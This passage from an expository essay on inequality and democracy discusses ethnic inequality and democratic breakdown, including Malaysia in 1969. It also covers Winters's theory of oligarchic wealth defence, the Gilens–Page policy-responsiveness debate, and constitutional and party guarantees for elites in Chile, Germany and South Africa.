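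This claim is stronger than Houle's because it does not require equality within groups. It also rests partly on expert opinion. Experts who know that a democracy later collapsed may remember its ethnic divisions as worse than they seemed at the time. Leipziger found a similar association with survey data on education, which is less open to this bias.

Economic inequality between ethnic groups may also contribute to the gradual erosion of democracy. Panzano (2023), in *Do mutually reinforcing cleavages harm democracy?*, studied democracies and dictatorships since 1981. He found that democracy scores tended to fall as this inequality grew, and that its growth made a sustained decline more likely to begin. He suggests that leaders can remove democratic safeguards more easily when ethnic divisions matter more to voters.

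Democracy may in turn narrow these gaps. Leipziger found that democratization reduced ethnic inequality by between 5% and 10% where it had been high, with the strongest effect after 15 to 20 years. A new democracy would therefore face most of the danger before it saw most of the benefit. Narrowing the gaps might not protect it either. Bolivia greatly reduced ethnic inequality after 1982, but by his count its democracy still broke down in 2019. He warns that formerly dominant groups may turn against democracy if they lose their privileges too abruptly.

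### Richer and poorer groups in civil wars

*Horizontal Inequalities and Ethno-nationalist Civil War* (Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch, 2011) combined maps of ethnic settlement around the world with estimates of local wealth. It covered both richer and poorer groups because they have different reasons to fight. In highly unequal societies, groups much richer or poorer than the national average fought more often than groups near it.

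Yugoslavia had separatist conflicts in both its richest and poorest regions. Slovenia and Croatia were the richest republics, and many people there resented paying to support poorer regions. Both declared independence in 1991 and had to fight for it. Kosovo, which had an Albanian majority, was the poorest part of the country, and an armed rebellion began there later in the decade. A rich region may want to leave to keep its wealth, and a poor one to escape a government it blames for its poverty.

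The method works best when each group has its own territory, because it cannot separate the incomes of groups that live in the same streets. The wealth estimates also came from 1990 alone. Cederman, Weidmann and Bormann (2015), in *Triangulating horizontal inequality*, acknowledged that the link between group inequality and conflict remained controversial, partly because group differences are hard to measure.

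A rich group that is scattered across a country cannot easily secede, so it has to protect itself in national politics. If it is also a minority, the poorer majority can outvote it.

### Malaysia in 1969

In Malaysia, the Chinese minority was richer on average than the Malays. Under British rule, Chinese immigrants and their descendants worked mainly in tin mining and trade, Indians worked mainly on rubber estates, and most Malays remained in farming and fishing villages. By 1970, Malays made up a little over half of the population of the Malay peninsula, where most of the country's people lived, and the Chinese made up about a third. The average Chinese household had about 2.3 times the income of the average Malay household. Malays owned about 2% of the shares in the country's companies, compared with 27% for the Chinese and more than 60% for foreigners.

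Malays, however, had more political power. The 1957 constitution gave them a "special position", with reserved places in the civil service, scholarships and business licences. In return, Chinese and Indian residents could obtain citizenship more easily. The country was governed by the Alliance, a coalition of the main Malay party, which led it, and a Chinese and an Indian party. In Stewart's view, such an arrangement is less likely to lead to conflict than one in which a single group lacks both wealth and power, because each side has something to lose.

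Malaysia's democracy still broke down. In the election of 10 May 1969, the Alliance kept its majority in parliament but won less than half of the vote. Opposition parties with mostly Chinese supporters celebrated in the streets of Kuala Lumpur. On 13 May, supporters of the main Malay party gathered for a counter-demonstration, and crowds began attacking Chinese residents. The official death toll was 196, most of them Chinese, and other estimates are several times higher. The government declared an emergency and suspended parliament, and a council under the deputy prime minister, Abdul Razak, ruled by decree until February 1971. When parliament returned, it amended the constitution so that even its own members could be prosecuted for questioning the Malays' special position.

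The leaders who suspended Malaysia's parliament came from the poorer majority and already controlled the government, whereas in models of redistribution the rich end democracy to avoid redistribution to the poor. The case fits Houle's finding that groups in government are more likely to start a breakdown, but not his finding about richer groups. Malaysia also did not meet his condition of equality within groups. The Gini within each main group was above 0.4, and the economist Sudhir Anand estimated that gaps between the groups accounted for only about a tenth of the peninsula's income inequality. Malaysia is not in Houle's data. The same coalition won every national election until 2018, so a rule that requires a change of power before a country counts as democratic would classify Malaysia as authoritarian throughout that period.

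In 1971 the Malaysian government launched the New Economic Policy, a twenty-year programme to reduce poverty among all groups and to end the link between ethnicity and occupation. It set quotas for Malays at universities, and state funds bought company shares on their behalf. The target was for Malays and other indigenous people to own 30% of company shares by 1990. Their share reached about 19% by the official count, and the ratio of Chinese to Malay household income fell to about 1.7. The Chinese share of company ownership also rose, to about 45%, because most of the Malay gains came at the expense of foreign owners. Fast economic growth made the policy easier for the Chinese to accept.

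### How much politicians make the boundary matter

Many peaceful countries have ethnic differences, and some scholars conclude that these differences become dangerous only when politicians decide to use them. The political scientist Daniel Posner studied the Chewa and the Tumbuka, two peoples who live on both sides of the border between Malawi and Zambia. They were political rivals in Malawi and allies in Zambia, although their cultural differences were the same in both countries. Posner argues that each group was large enough in Malawi to be a useful base for a politician, while both were too small in Zambia. On this view, inequality between groups may matter little except as an issue politicians can use to win support.

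Some of what happened in Malaysia supports this. The income gap existed across the peninsula, but most of the killing took place in and around Kuala Lumpur, where the Malay crowd had gathered at the home of a leading local politician. The crisis also weakened the prime minister, Tunku Abdul Rahman, and Razak replaced him in 1970. The Malaysian writer Kua Kia Soong has argued that Razak's allies planned the violence to replace him, though others dispute this. Even the category of "Malay" was partly political. The constitution defined a Malay as a Muslim who habitually speaks Malay and follows Malay custom, so many descendants of immigrants from Java and Sumatra counted as Malay.

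But the Alliance's leaders had also spent more than a decade trying to contain the conflict by settling disputes among themselves and sharing out parliamentary seats before elections. In 1969, many Malays left the Alliance for an Islamic party that accused it of conceding too much, and many Chinese turned to parties that demanded equal treatment. If politicians could decide how much ethnicity mattered, the Alliance should have been able to keep it from dividing voters.

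Evidence from other countries also suggests that voters respond to the gap itself. Houle, Kenny and Park argue in *The Structure of Ethnic Inequality and Ethnic Voting* that people are more likely to vote along ethnic lines when inequality between groups is high, especially when there is little inequality within each group. Nearly every country has ambitious politicians, so they alone cannot explain why ethnic appeals succeed in some places and fail in others. In Malaysia, politicians probably influenced when and where the violence began and who benefited from it, while the division of work and wealth helps explain why so many people were ready to listen to them.

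Malaysia's New Economic Policy narrowed the economic gap between Malays and other groups, but its quotas also reinforced the division between them. Officials had to record who was Malay, and politicians could win votes by promising to protect the quotas. Malaysia has not had another riot on the scale of 1969, but it is hard to tell how much of the peace was due to greater equality. The government also restricted public debate and brought several opposition parties into its coalition, and incomes rose quickly in every group.

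## How the wealthy protect their fortunes and shape policy in democracies

A democracy can survive by every standard measure while its richest citizens decide much of what the government does. Przeworski's rule concerns only how governments win and lose office. V-Dem asks its experts how evenly political power is spread across income groups, but their answers don't affect its score for electoral democracy. A country could therefore keep a high score for decades while its parliament rarely passed a law that rich people opposed.

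Some researchers study how people with enormous fortunes protect them. Others measure policy responsiveness, or how closely government decisions follow the preferences of a group of citizens. In this second kind of research, the "rich" are usually the top tenth or fifth by income, few of whom have an enormous fortune.

### Wealth as a source of power

The political scientist Jeffrey Winters argued in *Oligarchy* (2011) that great wealth is a distinct source of political power. In FORO's interview *Beyond Elites* (2025), he distinguishes oligarchs from elites, his term for people with far more power than the average citizen. Martin Luther King belonged to an elite because millions of people admired him, so his power depended on their continued approval. An oligarch's power comes from a fortune, which does not depend on anyone's approval and can pay for almost any kind of political activity.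 One person can be both, as when a billionaire wins the presidency.

Winters thinks oligarchs share one political goal, wealth defence, which means protecting their fortunes from seizure and taxation. They disagree about many other policies. George Soros, for example, has funded liberal causes, while Timothy Mellon has funded Donald Trump. Oligarchs don't need to organise to defend their wealth, whereas poor people who want higher taxes on the rich have to act together. Someone facing a tax bill of $100 million gains by paying lawyers $5 million to halve it, even if no other rich person does the same.

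Winters's new book, *The Blind Spot* (2026), compares the wealth of the richest people with that of ordinary people. According to a review in Prospect, the 600 richest men in ancient Rome were on average 16,000 times as wealthy as ordinary people in the empire, while the equivalent ratio for the Forbes list of the richest Americans was 136,000 in 2024. In an interview with Democracy Now!, Winters said the average member of the Forbes 400 was 140,000 times as wealthy as the median American.

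These ratios are so high partly because they compare the richest with the median. Mean wealth in the United States is several times the median, so using the mean would make the ratios several times smaller. A huge ratio can also go with a small share of total wealth. At 136,000 to one, the 400 richest people own as much as 54 million people with median wealth, but that is only a few per cent of American household wealth. Harrington thought a small group would rule if it owned three quarters of the land. The Forbes 400 own far too little to dominate the economy by themselves, so if they have great political power, it must come from how they can use their money.

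### The wealth defence industry

Winters calls the lawyers, accountants, wealth managers and lobbyists who serve oligarchs the "wealth defense industry". According to Prospect, they hide money in structures that would take tax inspectors years to untangle, lobby for laws that keep ownership secret, and place tax lawyers in the government departments that write and enforce the rules. One current favourite is the large partnership, which involves so many parties that, by Winters's figures, any attempt by the Internal Revenue Service to find something wrong has a 99.95% chance of failing.

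The industry grew quickly in the 1970s. In 1973, an IRS investigator named Richard Jaffe obtained the secret client list of Castle Bank in the Bahamas, which included the hotel billionaire Abram Pritzker and Henry Ford II. That May, President Nixon chose a tax lawyer, Donald Alexander, to run the IRS. Alexander cut its intelligence budget and removed a question about foreign accounts from the tax form. Winters reports that Alexander also stopped all but one of 483 criminal tax cases against oligarchs that the IRS was preparing for trial.

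Only the very rich can use this industry profitably. Suppose a scheme costs $2 million a year and saves a tenth of a person's income in tax. A surgeon who earns $500,000 would save only $50,000, while an investor who earns $500 million would save $50 million. A progressive income tax may therefore fall hardest on well-paid professionals, who face the top rates but can't afford to avoid them.

The scale of avoidance is uncertain. Winters told FORO that $30 trillion to $40 trillion sits in offshore secrecy jurisdictions. But the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute, estimated offshore household wealth at about $12 trillion in 2022 and thought that owners paid the tax due on most of it. Prospect cites an IRS estimate that Americans failed to pay $696 billion of the tax they owed for 2022. That figure covers all taxpayers, including small businesses that hide cash income, so oligarchs account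 for only part of it.

### Why oligarchs can live with democracy

Where the law does not protect property, rich people have to hire armed men or seek the favour of a ruler who has them. In a state with reliable courts and police, the government can protect their property for them. The main threat to their wealth is then taxation, which they can fight with lawyers. Winters calls this arrangement a civil oligarchy and thinks it is compatible with free elections. Citizens can vote and speak freely, and oligarchs can use their money in politics with few limits.

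Winters adds that democracy is in danger when voters threaten this balance. He says that in Latin America democracy has usually been "the first casualty" and has returned once oligarchs felt safe. This claim resembles models in which the rich overthrow democracies to avoid redistribution, but Haggard and Kaufman found that most breakdowns between 1980 and 2000 did not fit those models. Winters could reply that few elected governments seriously threatened the rich in those years. But if both low taxes and coups count as evidence of oligarchic power, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it.

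The United States taxed oligarchs heavily after the Great Depression, and its democracy survived. Its top rate of income tax reached 94% during the Second World War and stayed above 90% for most of the following two decades, and Winters says that the wealth of the richest 1% stopped growing between about 1935 and 1975. He explains this by arguing that oligarchs are strongest in ordinary politics, while deep crises disrupt their influence and make politicians consider measures they would normally reject. The American case suggests that a democracy can sometimes overcome wealth defence without provoking a coup, although in the United States this took a depression and a world war.

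### Whose preferences predicted American policy

The best-known study of government responsiveness is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002 that asked whether people favoured a particular policy change. For each question, they estimated support at the 50th percentile of income, to represent average citizens, and at the 90th, to represent economic elites. They also recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed the change, and whether the government adopted it within four years.

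They first tested each group's preferences separately, then put all three into one model to find out how much each mattered with the others held constant. Bashir (2015) reprints the estimates in *Testing Inferences about American politics*. Larger numbers mean that adoption rose more steeply with a group's support.

| | Tested alone | Tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
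| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

In the combined model, a policy change had about an 18% chance of adoption if one in five economic elites supported it, and about a 45% chance if four in five did. Support among average citizens made almost no difference, and Gilens and Page concluded that these citizens had little or no independent influence. They were more likely to get what they wanted if the elite wanted it too.

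Many journalists took this to mean that the United States was an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page had not used that word for their result. Their economic elites, represented by households at the 90th income percentile, were also much less rich than Winters's oligarchs. Such a household had an income of about $146,000 in 2012.

### Objections to the American result

Bashir's main objection is that the two income groups agreed too often for the model to separate their influence. Across the 1,779 questions, the correlation between their preferences was 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for errors that affected both groups' answers. Bashir simulated data with the same properties, but made average citizens about half as influential as elites. The method still estimated average citizens' influence at close to zero in more than a fifth of the trials. The problem disappeared when he made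 the two groups' preferences less similar.

Gilens replied in 2016 that this critique was misplaced. Bashir's own figures also give the original result some support. The published estimates were about two and a half times as likely to appear if average citizens had almost no influence as if they had half the influence of elites. The simulation therefore makes the finding less certain but doesn't show that it is wrong.

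Other critics counted who won when high-income and middle-income people disagreed. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (Elkjær and Klitgaard, 2021) describes a study by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, who used Gilens's data. Majorities of the two groups disagreed on only about one proposed change in ten. When they did, the high-income group got its way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. With fewer than 200 disagreements, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

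Win rates can be misleading, however, because the government usually leaves policy unchanged. It adopted 588 of the 1,779 proposals, or about a third. Bashir notes that when average citizens disagreed with elites, they more often wanted to keep the existing policy. Suppose average citizens opposed change in 60 of 100 disagreements and supported it in the other 40, and the government adopted a third of the proposals regardless of what either group wanted. Average citizens would win 53 of the disagreements and elites 47. If elites instead won 53, the totals would still look nearly equal, but elites would be winning more often than they would with no influence.

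Peter Enns, a political scientist, argued in 2015 that lower-income groups can be well represented even when they disagree with richer ones, because income groups tend to rank policies in the same order. If 30%, 50% and 70% of middle-income people support three policies, and 40%, 60% and 80% of high-income people support the same three, a government that followed the high-income group would still favour the policies middle-income people liked best. Gilens answered that representation by coincidence was a "pale, counterfeit" version of democracy. Citizens who get what they want only because richer people want it too have no assurance of getting it when the two groups' interests diverge.

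The disagreement is partly about whether democracy should give citizens control over the government or the policies they prefer. Average Americans got the policies they preferred nearly as often as high-income Americans did, but this is poor evidence that average Americans controlled the government.

### The dispute over Simpson's paradox

Gilens restricted some of his tests to policies on which income groups differed noticeably, and found that outcomes followed only the preferences of the affluent. Enns now argues that this restriction created the result. Enns and the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed Enns's new article in a blog post, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026).

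Enns's argument depends on Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two sets of data disappears in the combined data. The made-up figures below show how this could happen, assuming the same number of policies in each row.

| | Middle-income support | High-income support | Share of policies adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income people keener | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| High-income people keener | 50% | 70% | 45% |
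| Middle-income people keener | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Middle-income people keener | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Among the policies that high-income people liked more, the adoption rate rises from 35% to 45% as middle-income support rises. It also rises by ten points among the policies that middle-income people liked more. Across all four rows, however, the government adopts 35% of policies whether middle-income support is 30%, 50% or 70%, which makes that support seem not to matter. Enns reports that Gilens's data contain a paradox of this kind, and that policy does respond to the general public.

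A government that listened only to high-income people would also produce these figures, though, because the share adopted in every row equals ten points plus half of high-income support. Middle-income support would still appear to matter, because it rises with high-income support within each pair of rows. The paradox shows that Gilens's test could miss middle-income influence, but finding the paradox does not prove that this influence exists.

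Enns acknowledges that policies were more likely to be adopted when affluent people supported them more than others did, but he doubts that this was a political advantage. He thinks the idea that officials track the gap in support between groups is absurd. In the example, officials would not need to track it, because following the affluent would produce the gap's apparent effect. Gelman suggests that geography could also matter, because upper-income voters differ more between Republican and Democratic states than lower-income voters do. Politicians' positions may therefore match those of richer voters even if politicians are not especially responsive to them.

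Enns and Gelman agree that surveys of the top tenth or fifth reveal little about the super-rich, and both think influence probably rises steeply near the top. Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright had made the same point about surveys in 2013, arguing that researchers have to survey the wealthiest 1% directly to learn what they think.

### Germany and other European democracies

Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer repeated Gilens's US study in Germany and got very similar results. If private campaign money explained unequal responsiveness, Germany should be much more equal than the United States, because it has stronger unions and gives political parties public funding.

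Mathisen, Schakel and colleagues (2023), in *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe*, a chapter of *Unequal Democracies*, combined the German data with studies of the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. They used nearly 2,000 survey questions about policy changes and checked whether each change happened within two years. In all four countries, policy followed the preferences of high-income people more closely than those of middle- or low-income people. When they tested each group separately and pooled the countries, the estimated link between a group's support and policy was about half as strong for middle-income people as for high-income people, and about a quarter as strong for low-income people.

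They then kept only the questions on which middle- and high-income support differed by at least ten percentage points. An extra ten points of support among high-income people raised the chance of adoption by about five points, while extra support among middle-income people had no significant effect. Enns's objection to this kind of restriction also applies to this test.

Left-leaning governments favoured high-income people less than right-leaning governments did in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. In Norway they appeared to favour them more, but this difference disappeared when Mathisen and colleagues looked only at economic and welfare policies.

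### How results depend on the method

Elkjær and Klitgaard collected 1,163 estimates of responsiveness from 25 studies. They compared the estimates for high-income people with those for poor and middle-income people in the same model or study.

| Result of the comparison | High-income and poor people | High- and middle-income people |
|---|---|---|
| High-income people better represented | About two thirds | About 60% |
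| Roughly equal | 5% | 15% |
| Lower-income group better represented | 12% | About 10% |
| Ambiguous | 18% | 14% |

Most of the evidence suggests that richer people have more influence over policy, but the size of their advantage depends heavily on the statistical model. The most extreme finding is that policy follows the rich and moves against the wishes of the poor. Elkjær and Klitgaard estimate that a study has an 8% chance of finding this if it tests each income group separately, and a 59% chance if it puts them in one model. The choice of model matters as much in Europe as in the United States. Elkjær and Klitgaard think this may indicate a statistical problem, because poorer people are usually thought to have more influence in European welfare states, and an accurate method should reflect that.

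Surveys may measure poorer people's preferences less accurately, perhaps because poorer people have less information about the policies. If two groups want nearly the same thing, a model that includes both will attribute most of the influence to the group whose preferences were measured better. Poor people could then seem to have no influence even if the government gave everyone's preferences equal weight.

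Results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. Mads Elkjær and Torben Iversen studied social spending in 21 democracies and found that short-term changes followed the preferences of the rich, while the long-run level was closer to what the middle class wanted. In *Unequal Democracies* (2024), an issue of the newsletter Democracy and Autocracy about a volume edited by Noam Lupu and Jonas Pontusson, Elkjær argues that studies of redistribution often miss much of what governments do. They tend to use household surveys that omit the highest incomes, and to leave out pensioners and services such as schools and health care. He and Iversen used tax data and found considerably more redistribution to lower-income groups. Lupu and Pontusson maintain that governments have failed to offset rising inequality and have sometimes added to it.

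### Five channels of influence

Even if the rich have more influence, studies of responsiveness cannot show how they get it. They could plausibly get it through donations, lobbying, holding office, owning media or threatening to withhold investment. For the first four, researchers have used experiments, accidents of timing and close elections to identify some effects, but seldom an effect on national policy. The causal evidence is weakest for the investment threat.

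Donations can decide which candidates are able to run. HuffPost's *Oligarchy and Democracy in America* claims that Supreme Court decisions have given a few Americans up to 40,000 times the "money voice" of their fellow citizens, and says that one billionaire kept Newt Gingrich's presidential campaign going for months in 2012. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donors get better access. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters, and randomly chose which offices to tell that the supporters were donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend if their office had been told.

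Access may not change policy, though. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch compared companies whose favoured candidates had narrowly won or lost. They found no evidence that a win increased a company's value, and could rule out an average gain of more than 0.3%. Because the study covers companies' donations, it is weaker evidence about billionaires who want lower taxes on personal fortunes.

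**Lobbying** gives organised interests influence over details of laws that few voters follow. Companies do much of this lobbying, so a rich shareholder can benefit without contacting a politician. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied American lobbyists who had worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24% on average. Clients were evidently paying for a personal connection as well as expertise, but the study did not measure whether it won them better laws.

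Lupu and Pontusson suggest that business lobbying could explain some of the apparent influence of affluent citizens. If businesses persuade the government to cut a tax and most people at the 90th income percentile also wanted the cut, researchers comparing policy with public opinion may attribute it to those people's influence. By the same reasoning, union lobbying could explain some of the apparent influence of poorer citizens, and union membership has fallen in rich democracies since the 1970s.

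**Office-holding** matters because politicians have their own experiences and interests. Lupu and Nicholas Carnes show that people from less affluent backgrounds are under-represented in political office in democracies around the world. Patricia Kirkland studied close mayoral elections in American cities, where chance largely decides which candidate wins. Cities that narrowly elected a business owner or executive spent more on infrastructure and less on redistributive programmes than those that narrowly rejected one. This is some of the best causal evidence for any of the channels, but mayors have much less control over redistribution than national governments. Middle-class people are also well represented in most European parliaments, so politicians' backgrounds cannot easily explain why policy there seems to follow the preferences of high-income people more than those of middle-income people.

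**Media ownership** can affect what people know and how they vote. Cable companies introduced Fox News, a conservative channel controlled by Rupert Murdoch's company, in some American towns before others. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan used these differences to estimate that it raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that had it by 2000. In 2017, the Sinclair Broadcast Group bought several local television stations. Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain found that the stations then covered more national politics, at the expense of local news, and that their coverage became more conservative. Small changes in votes can decide a close election, but neither study traced the effect through to policies that favoured the owners.

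**The threat to withhold investment** may work without anyone stating it. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in the 1970s that governments avoid policies that businesses dislike because they fear voters would blame them for the resulting unemployment. A common example is France, where François Mitterrand's Socialist government nationalised banks and introduced a wealth tax after winning power in 1981, then turned to austerity in 1983 after money had left the country and the franc had lost value. But France also had high inflation and a trade deficit, so the change may have had several causes.

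If the wealthy threaten to move themselves or their money over higher taxes and the threat works, the government backs down and nobody has to move anything. Successful threats are therefore harder to study than what happens after governments raise taxes. Cristobal Young and colleagues found that only about 2.4% of American millionaires moved to another state in a given year, compared with 2.9% of the general population, and that differences in state taxes had a small effect on where they moved. Politicians may therefore overestimate how many rich residents would leave. But rich people can move their money without moving themselves, and politicians' fear of losing them can keep taxes low even when it is exaggerated.

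Lupu and Pontusson think this pressure could also vary with the state of public finances. Poorer citizens tend to favour costly policies such as generous unemployment benefits. When financial markets push a government to cut spending, those policies may be harder to adopt than the cheaper ones affluent citizens prefer. But a government short of money also has more reason to tax high incomes.

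## Guarantees that have let very unequal democracies survive

Lobbying and tax planning help the rich keep more of their money in a democracy, but do little to reassure them before a country's first free election, when nobody knows who will win or how much the winners will take. In some very unequal countries, the rich were better protected by a constitution that limited what a new majority could do, or by a conservative party with a good chance of winning.

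### How a constitution can protect the rich

Before they give up power, rulers can reduce the commitment problem by using the constitution to limit what later majorities may do. They can require more votes to change those limits than their opponents are likely to win, and leave in place judges or officers who will enforce the limits.

In the earlier tax model, a constitutional cap of 20% on the tax would cut the loss to the rich from 49% of their income to 17% in the country where the richest tenth receives 60% of all income. A coup that cost them a year's income would then take about six years to pay for itself instead of two.

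If mean income is 100, the cap leaves each poor person with about 54 instead of 60. In the earlier example, a revolution would have given them 56, so they would accept a cap only if it were 28% or higher. A constitution that protects the rich too much may therefore fail to prevent a revolt.

In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), the political scientists Albertus and Menaldo argue that elites often have good reason to want such a bargain. Dictatorship is dangerous even for insiders, because a new faction may seize their property and a dictator's allies may jail or kill him. Ansell and Samuels make a similar argument about rich people outside the regime.

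Albertus and Menaldo counted 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them (66%), the new democracy inherited a constitution that a dictatorship had adopted. After 1950 the share was 70%. They recorded these features in the inherited constitutions:

| Feature | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Ban on left-wing parties, directly or through a court | 56 |
| Proportional representation for at least some seats | 48 |
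| Second legislative chamber | 43 |
| Explicit protection of property | at least 42 |
| Ban on retroactive punishment | at least 38 |
| Federalism | 16 |

Constitutions written by elected assemblies often have some of these features too. Proportional representation helps any small party, and a ban on retroactive punishment protects everyone. The table therefore overstates how often outgoing rulers designed the rules for their own benefit.

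Democracies with inherited constitutions did, however, tax and spend less than other democracies. Their government spending was lower by about 1.8% of national income, their social spending by 0.5%, and their revenue from taxes on income, profits and capital gains by about 0.6%. These estimates compare each country with itself over time, but they cannot fully separate the effect of the constitution from that of a powerful elite, which might have kept taxes low anyway.

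Former rulers also fared better under constitutions inherited from the dictatorship. Of 113 dictators who were the last to rule before democracy, 19 suffered exile, prison or death within a year of leaving office. Albertus and Menaldo estimate that punishment was 25% less likely under such a constitution.

None of these results shows that inherited constitutions helped democracies last. Argentina became democratic under an inherited constitution in 1912, 1946, 1958, 1963 and 1973, and each time the army later overthrew the new government or an elected successor.

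### Chile's 1980 constitution

General Augusto Pinochet took power in Chile in a 1973 coup. In September 1980 he put a new constitution to a vote, under a state of emergency and with no organised opposition. The constitution included a timetable for returning to elections, and in 1988 a majority of voters refused him another term. The regime then changed the rules before the election of December 1989.

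Several provisions protected wealth directly. The state had to pay market value for anything it expropriated, and nobody could investigate how the regime had privatised state companies. Unions could not bargain with more than one firm at a time. Congress could cut the spending in the president's budget but not increase it.

Other provisions made these hard to change. Amendments needed three fifths or two thirds of both chambers, depending on the subject. Each electoral district had two seats, and the leading alliance won both only if it got more than twice as many votes as the runner-up. If the centre-left won 60% in a district and the right won 35%, each took one seat. In 1989 the right won 34% of the vote and 40% of the seats in the lower chamber. Appointed senators helped it control the upper chamber until 1998.

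Albertus and Menaldo report that Chile's Gini rose from the low 50s at the end of the dictatorship to above 55 a decade later, then fell back. Pinochet commanded the army until 1998 and died in 2006 without being convicted in Chile, though courts imprisoned some of his subordinates, including the former head of the secret police. The army backed its legal protections with shows of force in Santiago in 1990 and 1993, amid investigations into payments to Pinochet's son.

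Chile removed these protections slowly. The right agreed to abolish appointed senators in 2005, partly because centre-left presidents had begun to choose some of them. Congress replaced the two-seat system in 2015. By then the right had won the presidency in an ordinary election, in 2010, and it won again in 2017 and 2025.

### A conservative party that can win

In *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy*, Ziblatt (2017) argues that democracy's survival in Europe depended heavily on how well the old elites had organised for elections. Most scholars had concentrated on workers and middle-class liberals, but Ziblatt told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that he had read the papers of conservative politicians to learn how democracy's opponents coped with its rise.

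The rich are too few to win elections alone, so their party has to attract poorer voters with other issues, such as religion or national pride. If it wins often enough, its supporters can treat a defeat as temporary. In the tax example, if the rich lose nothing while their party governs and each side governs half the time, their average loss is about 25%, and a coup takes four years to pay for itself. A strong party can also choose its candidates carefully and keep extremists out.

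Britain's Conservatives built such a party after Parliament extended the vote to many working men. The Primrose League, founded in 1883, recruited more than a million people with patriotism and social events, and the party governed for most of the years from 1886 to 1905. The great landowners therefore had a good chance of winning under the new rules. But some Conservatives' loyalty to parliamentary rule had limits, and before the First World War they encouraged armed resistance to Irish self-government.

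German conservatives had less reason to build a party. Before 1918 they could rely on a Prussian voting system that gave bigger taxpayers more weight, on sympathetic officials, and on a landowners' lobby that campaigned for them. The revolution of 1918 ended most of these advantages. The main conservative party won about 20% of the vote in December 1924 and joined two governments, but it fell to 14% in 1928. Alfred Hugenberg, a newspaper owner hostile to the republic, then became its leader. Many moderates left, and in 1930 the party won only 7% while the Nazis won 18%. Hugenberg joined Hitler's cabinet in January 1933.

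A weak party made German democracy fragile because it gave propertied people little hope of protecting their interests through elections, and because its leaders could not stop voters and members from moving to the extreme right.

According to the Harvard Gazette (2018), Sweden, Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium also had strong conservative parties and became stable democracies, while Spain and Italy had weak ones. But the political scientist Jørgen Møller has argued that Denmark may contradict the theory. Germany also went through military defeat, hyperinflation and mass unemployment, which would have tested any party. Sweden also inherited a constitution that favoured its elite, so its history cannot show whether the party or the constitution mattered more.

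### South Africa's settlement

White South Africans made up little more than a tenth of the population when apartheid ended, so they could not expect to win a national election. Before the 1994 election, their governing party, the National Party, negotiated guarantees with the African National Congress, the main liberation movement. The interim constitution of 1993 let any party with 5% of the seats claim cabinet posts and any party with 20% name a deputy president. The National Party won 20% of the vote, and its leader, F. W. de Klerk, became a deputy to President Nelson Mandela. The arrangement could have lasted until 1999, but the National Party left the government in 1996.

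Albertus and Menaldo list further concessions. A "sunset clause" protected the jobs of soldiers, police and civil servants, most of them white. White minorities also gained a veto over some local policies.

They use South Africa as a leading example of democracy designed by an outgoing elite. Unlike in Chile, however, an elected assembly wrote the final constitution of 1996, although it had to follow principles the parties had agreed beforehand. Daily Maverick, a South African news site, said their definition of "elite-biased democracy" does not precisely fit the country. South Africa is also missing from their statistics, because their rule requires a change of ruling party and the ANC has never lost the presidency.

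The property clause in South Africa's 1996 constitution is weaker than Chile's. It lets the state expropriate land for redistribution if it pays "just and equitable" compensation, which must take account of both the market value and how the owner acquired the land. Changing the clause requires the support of two thirds of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces. In 2021 the ANC proposed an amendment to allow expropriation without compensation, but it got 204 votes and needed 267. A law signed in January 2025 allows the state to pay nothing in limited circumstances, without changing the clause.

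Property in South Africa had protection beyond the wording of the constitution's property clause. Between 2004 and 2009 the ANC held nearly 70% of the seats in parliament and governed all nine provinces, so it could have rewritten the clause, but it did not. It probably feared scaring off investors, and some of its leaders had become rich themselves.

Inequality in South Africa stayed extremely high. Albertus and Menaldo reported in 2018 that the Gini coefficient was above 0.63, higher than at the end of apartheid, and that black South Africans earned on average one sixth as much as white South Africans. Aroop Chatterjee, Léo Czajka and Amory Gethin estimated that the richest tenth owned about 86% of household wealth in 2017, and found no sign that this share had fallen since 1993.

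South Africa's democracy has also survived, though with damage. The 1996 constitution is still in force after thirty years. Corruption under President Zuma weakened public institutions, and more than 350 people died in riots after a court jailed him in 2021. Rau and Stokes's equation predicts a high risk of democratic erosion in a country this unequal. But when the ANC won only 40% of the vote in 2024, it accepted the loss of its majority and formed a coalition that included the Democratic Alliance, a party with strong support among white voters. The election result brought back power-sharing, although the constitution did not require it.

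### What the majority gives up

These guarantees make democracy safer for the rich by blocking some of what the majority wants. A conservative party has to win voters over at each election, while a constitution can limit what they can change for decades. Democracies later replaced 26 of the 80 inherited constitutions, and Albertus and Menaldo found only twelve major amendments that favoured the majority. Large changes usually came after the most powerful members of the old regime had died.

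Anger can build up while these guarantees hold. In a 2021 Afrobarometer survey, about two thirds of South Africans said they would give up elections for an unelected government that could provide security, jobs and housing. In 2024 two parties that wanted to expropriate land without compensation together won 24% of the vote, and the larger one also wanted parliament to have authority over the constitution. Democracy Digest's *Why so many democracies are breaking down* quotes Albertus and Menaldo's argument that the roots of breakdown often lie in constitutions themselves. Rules that protect a country against a coup may therefore make it more vulnerable to an elected leader who promises to scrap them.

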